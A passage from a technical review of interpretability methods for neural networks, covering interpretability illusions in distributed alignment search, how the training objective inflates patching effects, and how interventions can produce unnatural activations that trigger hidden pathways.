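so for a hidden activation $h$ it adds $(b^\top h)\,a$ to the MLP's output. We can get a similar result by leaving the weights alone and replacing $h$ with $h-(v^\top h)\,v$, where $v$ can have any length. This adds $-(v^\top h)\,W_{out}v$ to the output.

The two changes match if $W_{out}v$ equals $a$ and $v^\top h$ equals $-b^\top h$. Adding a kernel vector to $v$ changes $v^\top h$ but not $W_{out}v$. We can therefore use the kernel part of $v$ to set when the change switches on, and the rest of $v$ to set what it adds to the output.

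Makelov and colleagues could closely approximate ROME's edits this way in layers 20 to 35. They scored each change by how far it raised the new answer's probability, where a score of 1 means the probability rose to 1. When they removed the kernel part of $v$, every score fell below 0.001. An edit can therefore succeed by activating a dormant direction, whether or not the layer stored the fact. This is acceptable when the aim is to change the model, but a successful edit doesn't show where the fact is stored.

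### Is it an illusion?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who include the developers of DAS, reject the label "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They agree that such directions are probably common in MLPs, but regard them as a fact about the geometry of representations.

Their main argument is that a direction can be the right one even if part of it lies in the kernel. Different inputs change the hidden layer in many directions, and those changes need not be perpendicular to the kernel. A direction that matches how the model represents something will therefore usually lie partly in the kernel, and rejecting it on those grounds would mean rejecting good explanations.

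They illustrate this with the toy network. The direction $h_3=(0,0,1)$ carries the signal, but it is the sum of a kernel part, $(0,-0.4,0.8)$, and a remainder, $(0,0.4,0.2)$. Patching from 5 into 1 along $h_3$ gives an output of 5, while their calculation with the remainder alone gives only 1.8, so even the correct direction looks like an illusion by this test.

The calculation gives 1.8 only because the remainder has a length of about 0.45. Patching along a direction normally requires a unit vector, and if we rescale the remainder to length 1, the output is 5 again. Wu and colleagues write that rescaling would make the apparent illusion larger, but here rescaling removes it. However, the rescaled test also gives 5 for the illusory direction $(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$. This network has only one direction perpendicular to its kernel, so every direction with a part outside the kernel passes. The example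 therefore shows that the test can accept bad directions, but not that it rejects good ones.

Wu and colleagues also argue that a network can have more than one correct description. If we rotate the toy network's hidden numbers so that $(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$ becomes a coordinate, the three coordinates contribute $x$, $-x$ and $x$ to the output. We can then say that the network copies its input through the first coordinate, and patching that coordinate changes the output as we would then expect. We may not be able to tell which description is true from interventions on real inputs alone.

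Makelov and colleagues accept that the distinction is artificial in the toy network, but argue that in a transformer the equivalent rotation would have to mix an MLP's activations with the residual stream. Attention heads and MLPs seem to have different functions, so such a mixture would probably make a worse explanation.

Wu and colleagues also object to the experiments. The MLP direction changed only 4.2% of the answers, whereas DAS had reached about 85% in earlier work on a larger model. They would count 4.2% as a failure to find anything. They also point out that the logit gap can shrink a lot while the model's behaviour hardly changes. For example, if the right name's probability falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the gap shrinks by about half.

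GPT-2 is much more confident than that on this task. The average gap is about 3.5, so it favours the right name by about 33 to 1. Halving the gap reduces these odds to about 6 to 1, which is a considerable effect for one direction in one MLP. But researchers who judged DAS only by how often the answer changed would have rejected this direction, so the illusion would not have misled them.

The objection to the experiment on facts is stronger. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts and evaluated it on the same pair. Such a direction only has to make the model return the other fact's answer, and many directions may do this without generalising to other facts. The experiment shows that a patch can change an answer through a dormant direction, but it doesn't show that a properly tested DAS study would lead to this mistake.

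Wu and colleagues repeated the two-name experiment and got nearly the same results, 4% for the MLP and 70% for the residual stream. They also traced where the information appears around layer 8. DAS scored about 11% on the residual stream entering the layer, 48% on the attention block's output and 69% on the residual stream leaving the layer. These scores support the view that the attention heads supply the order of the names and the MLP contributes little.

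The two groups largely agree about what GPT-2 does on this task, but they disagree about what it means when patching a subspace has an effect that patching the whole component doesn't. Wu and colleagues would treat a well-supported case as evidence of "latent causal structure". Makelov and colleagues concede that the MLP could contain two real signals that cancel, but consider this unlikely because strong signals would rarely cancel so exactly. The experiment with random weights supports their view by showing that such a direction can exist without the MLP having learned anything. But no experiment can decide whether a capacity that the model never uses should count as part of its structure.

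### When a part has more effect than the whole

In the two-dimensional example, the diagonals have effects of +1 and −1, which add up to the effect of patching everything, 0. Tanyel and Ayvaz prove that the effects of perpendicular parts always add up in this way to first order. Let $w$ be the gradient of the output and $\Delta$ the difference between the source and base activations. Patching the subspace spanned by the columns of $P_j$ changes the output by about $w^\top P_jP_j^\top\Delta$. If the subspaces are perpendicular and together fill the space, the projections of $\Delta$ add up to $\Delta$, so

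$$\sum_j w^\top P_jP_j^\top\Delta=w^\top\Delta .$$

Intervening on part of an activation can therefore have more effect than intervening on the whole only if the rest has the opposite effect. When this happens, the output doesn't ignore the rest, and the part doesn't necessarily isolate a concept better than the whole activation does, even though its effect is larger.

Patching a part of the source activation into the base gives the same activation as starting from the source and replacing the complement of that part with the base's. Patching in the whole source activation reproduces the output on the source input. If patching the part has more effect than patching the whole, the resulting output must differ from the output on the source input. Replacing the complement therefore changed the output, so the complement is not a part that the output ignores.

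To first order, the largest effect of any single direction is

$$\tfrac12\big(w^\top\Delta+\|w\|\,\|\Delta\|\big).$$

The effect of the best direction is always larger than $w^\top\Delta$, the effect of the whole of $\Delta$, unless $w$ and $\Delta$ point the same way. The best direction lies halfway between $w$ and $\Delta$. If the angle $\theta$ between them is below 90°, the best direction has $\tfrac12(1+1/\cos\theta)$ times the effect of the whole, which is 1.5 times at 60°. At 90° the whole has no effect but the best direction still does, as in the two-dimensional illusion.

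### How the training objective inflates the effect

The usual DAS loss, cross-entropy, keeps falling as the patch's effect grows, even after that effect exceeds the effect of switching the whole input. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested whether this explains why DAS so often beats whole-state patching. Using 90 tasks and fourteen models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters, they trained single directions in the last block's output at the final position, where whole-state patching has exactly the same effect as switching the input.

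When trained with cross-entropy, the direction had a significantly larger effect than whole-state patching in 1,103 of 1,168 combinations of model and task. The median effect was 1.64 to 3.00 times as large, depending on the model. When the same initial directions were instead trained with a squared error to match the effect of switching the input, the median distance from that effect was only 3.0%. Since only the objective had changed, it must account for most of the excess.

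The geometry also predicts how large the excess can get. On tasks with two possible answers, the median angle between the output's gradient and the average change in the activation was 79.7°. At that angle, the formula gives a maximum effect about 3.3 times the effect of intervening on the whole activation. Predictions made from the angle before training were typically within 2% to 6% of the largest effect that a search could find. These predictions cover thirteen models and exclude Gemma-2-9B, because it caps its logits, which makes the approximation less accurate.

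Tanyel and Ayvaz also tested whether whole-state patching had less effect because some tasks changed the noun as well as its number, such as from "minister" to "senators". When they changed only the number, the trained direction still had more effect than the whole state in all 84 cases.

### At sites inside the network

Tanyel and Ayvaz also tested six models with up to a billion parameters at earlier layers, patching one part of the sentence at a time. DAS had significantly more effect than patching the whole activation at 16,489 of 18,221 sites. The table gives examples from Qwen2.5-0.5B on a film review containing the words "sweet" and "cherished". An effect of 1 equals the effect of switching the whole input. For the whole activation, Tanyel and Ayvaz patched the site alone or together with one other part of the sentence, and used whichever gave the site more effect.

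| Site | Whole activation | DAS | DAS, attention fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "sweet", layer 2 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| "cherished", layer 10 | 0.10 | 0.86 | 0.09 |
| "I", layer 16 | about 0 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Final activation | 1 | 2.98 | 2.98 |

For the last column, they fixed all later attention weights at their values on the base input. At "cherished", this removed almost all of the excess. If the two activations differ only in directions that a later attention head doesn't read, patching the whole activation leaves that head's attention to the site unchanged. But patching along a trained direction that mixes this difference with a direction the head does read can raise the attention. This is the same illusion, except that the attention head, rather than the output, ignores the difference.

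Across all sites, fixing the attention removed 58% of the excess but left 90% of the effect of whole-state patching. At the final activation, fixing the attention makes no difference because no attention layers follow.

At 4,300 sites, DAS changed the output even though whole-state patching had no significant positive effect. The DAS effects were mostly small (median 0.04), but a researcher who mapped only the DAS results might conclude that the model uses all these sites. When Tanyel and Ayvaz trained directions to match the effect of whole-state patching at each site, most of the excess disappeared here too.

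### Rescoring CausalGym

CausalGym ranks methods by how strongly their interventions change the output on 29 grammatical tasks. DAS comes first, with a median score two to three times that of whole-state patching. Tanyel and Ayvaz found an error in the benchmark's code that swaps two sets of token positions, which affects 19 of the tasks. On the other ten, DAS beat whole-state patching in all 90 combinations of task and model size, but the other methods did so in only 76 of 600 comparisons.

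They also rebuilt the benchmark's results in six models. Whole-state patching had about the same effect at the sites where DAS did best as at its own best sites. DAS therefore leads because its effect exceeds what the activations at those sites normally contribute, not because it finds better sites.

CausalGym reports similar evidence from a control that subtracts each method's score on a task with arbitrary labels from its score on the real task. After this subtraction, DAS beat whole-state patching on the median task at only the two smallest of nine model sizes.

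Some scores above 100% may not reflect a real excess. An earlier study reported that a single sentiment direction recovered 109.8% of the effect of switching the input. Tanyel and Ayvaz repeated the study and got 114.7%, with an interval of 85.0% to 137.4%, so the true value could well be 100% or less.

They propose that researchers report every learned effect alongside the effect of whole-state patching at the same site. If the learned effect is larger, the excess isn't extra evidence about the site. If whole-state patching has no clear effect, the learned effect isn't evidence that the model uses the site. They also recommend repeating the patch with attention fixed. The check needs at most five runs of the model per test pair and no training.

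The check compares the sizes of effects, so it can't establish whether a direction is the right one. The residual-stream direction that Makelov and colleagues validated fails the check because patching it reduces the logit gap more than patching the whole stream does. The illusory direction in their toy network passes because patching it has exactly the same effect as patching the whole. The check can also miss a site whose effect depends on patching three or more parts of the sentence together.

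### Activations that no input produces

The patch in the two-dimensional example produces $(0,1)$, which lies off the line through $A$ and $B$. Grant and colleagues studied how often interventions create unnatural activations and when this matters. They use the term "divergence" for the departure from the natural distribution.

Even a simple swap of coordinates between two natural activations can produce an unnatural one. Suppose a class's activations fill a disc of radius 1 around the origin. Taking the first coordinate from $(1,0)$ and the second from $(0,1)$ gives $(1,1)$, which is outside the disc because it is 1.41 from the centre. Grant and colleagues prove that swapping coordinates will eventually produce an unnatural activation for almost any shape, except a box whose sides line up with the coordinate axes.

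They also found divergence in language models with three common methods: adding the difference between two classes' means, replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions, and patching with Boundless DAS. They measured it with the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance that the points in one set must move to match the other set. In each case, the changed activations were farther from the natural ones than two samples of natural activations were from each other.

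The patched activation's length isn't enough to detect this, because $(0,1)$ is as long as $A$ and $B$. A patch along one direction also never moves an activation farther than patching the whole state would.

Divergence from natural activation values doesn't change the output if it stays within the behavioural null-space. Sometimes we need divergence to test whether the output ignores a subspace, because natural values can't reveal a dormant direction.

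### When a patch works for the wrong reason

Divergence does harm when it activates what Grant and colleagues call a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs. They give an example with four input numbers and three hidden units:

$$\begin{aligned}u_1&=\mathrm{ReLU}(0.75h_1+0.25h_2+0.5h_4-0.5),\\ u_2&=\mathrm{ReLU}(h_2-0.5),\\ u_3&=\mathrm{ReLU}(h_1+h_2-h_3-h_4).\end{aligned}$$

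The network outputs class A if the sum of the units is positive. Each class has two natural activations, and the difference between the classes' means is $(0.5,0.5,0,-0.5)$. Adding this difference to the class B activations should turn them into class A.

| Activation | $u_1$ | $u_2$ | $u_3$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: $(1,0,1,0)$ | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A: $(0,1,1,0)$ | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
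| B: $(0,0,1,0)$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B: $(0,0,1,1)$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First B, changed: $(0.5,0.5,1,-0.5)$ | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second B, changed: $(0.5,0.5,1,0.5)$ | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both changes give the expected answer, but the first works only through $u_3$, which is zero on every natural activation. Someone who looked only at the answers would wrongly conclude that the mean difference reproduces how the network recognises class A.

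The same change can have a different effect in another context. In an extended version of the example, $u_3$ and a context-dependent number $c$ together contribute to a third class, C. The changed activation still gives class A when $c$ is 0.5, but it gives class C when $c$ is 1, even though natural activations can give class C only when $c$ exceeds 1.25. Testing only with $c$ at 0.5 would miss this switch to class C.

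### Why a harmless change can spoil a claim about a middle layer

Even an intervention that never changes the output can mislead us about how the model computes it. Suppose a middle layer has two units, $p=\mathrm{ReLU}(a)$ and $q=\mathrm{ReLU}(a)$, and the output is $b+p-q$. On natural inputs $a$ is never positive, so both units are zero. If an intervention sets $a$ to 3, both units become 3, but they cancel and the output is still $b$.

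The output does not depend on $a$ at all, so this divergence does not invalidate a claim about the model's answers. But someone who recorded the middle layer during the intervention would see two active units and might conclude that both take part in the computation. They might also ablate $p$ in the patched run, see the output fall by 3 and conclude that $p$ is necessary for the model's output, even though ablating it on natural inputs would change nothing.

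Grant and colleagues point out that an intervention can mislead even within one matrix multiplication. Adding a kernel vector to an activation leaves the matrix's outputs the same, but it can change the individual products of weights and activations that add up to those outputs. The change is therefore harmless for a claim about the whole matrix, but it could make a claim about a single weight's contribution wrong.

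### Training patches to stay closer to natural activations

To reduce divergence, Grant and colleagues add a term to the DAS training loss. For each patch, they take natural activations whose variables have the values that the patched activation should have, and average them. If $\hat h$ is the patched activation and $h_{CL}$ is this average, the extra term is

$$L_{CL}=\tfrac12\|\hat h-h_{CL}\|^2-\tfrac12\cos(\hat h,h_{CL}).$$

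The total loss is $L_{DAS}+\varepsilon L_{CL}$, where $\varepsilon$ sets how strongly training favours natural activations. In a test with Boundless DAS on a language model with 7 billion parameters, small values of $\varepsilon$ brought the patched activations closer to the natural ones without lowering accuracy.

They tested a modified version on a small artificial classifier, applying the term only to the subspaces that should affect the output and leaving out the usual DAS loss. The earth mover's distance along the two relevant dimensions fell from 0.032 to 0.007, while accuracy stayed above 99%. When they trained the alignment on one group of classes and tested it on another, the new loss gave higher accuracy on the second group, and alignments with less divergence in training generally transferred better.

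The classifier is simple, so the gain in transfer may not carry over to language models. Grant and colleagues also acknowledge that a hidden pathway may still be active when divergence is lower, because a small change in the wrong direction may be enough to activate it.

The average can also be a bad target. In the example with three hidden units, the average of the two class A activations is $(0.5,0.5,1,0)$, which sets all three units to zero. The network wouldn't put this activation in class A, so training patches to resemble it could make them less like the activations that the network does put there. Grant and colleagues also consider projecting patched activations onto the region between natural ones. In the example, the projection lands on the same average, which removes the effect of the first change. They take this as confirmation that the effect came from divergence, but it is weak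 evidence, because the network wouldn't put that average in class A even though it lies between natural class A activations.
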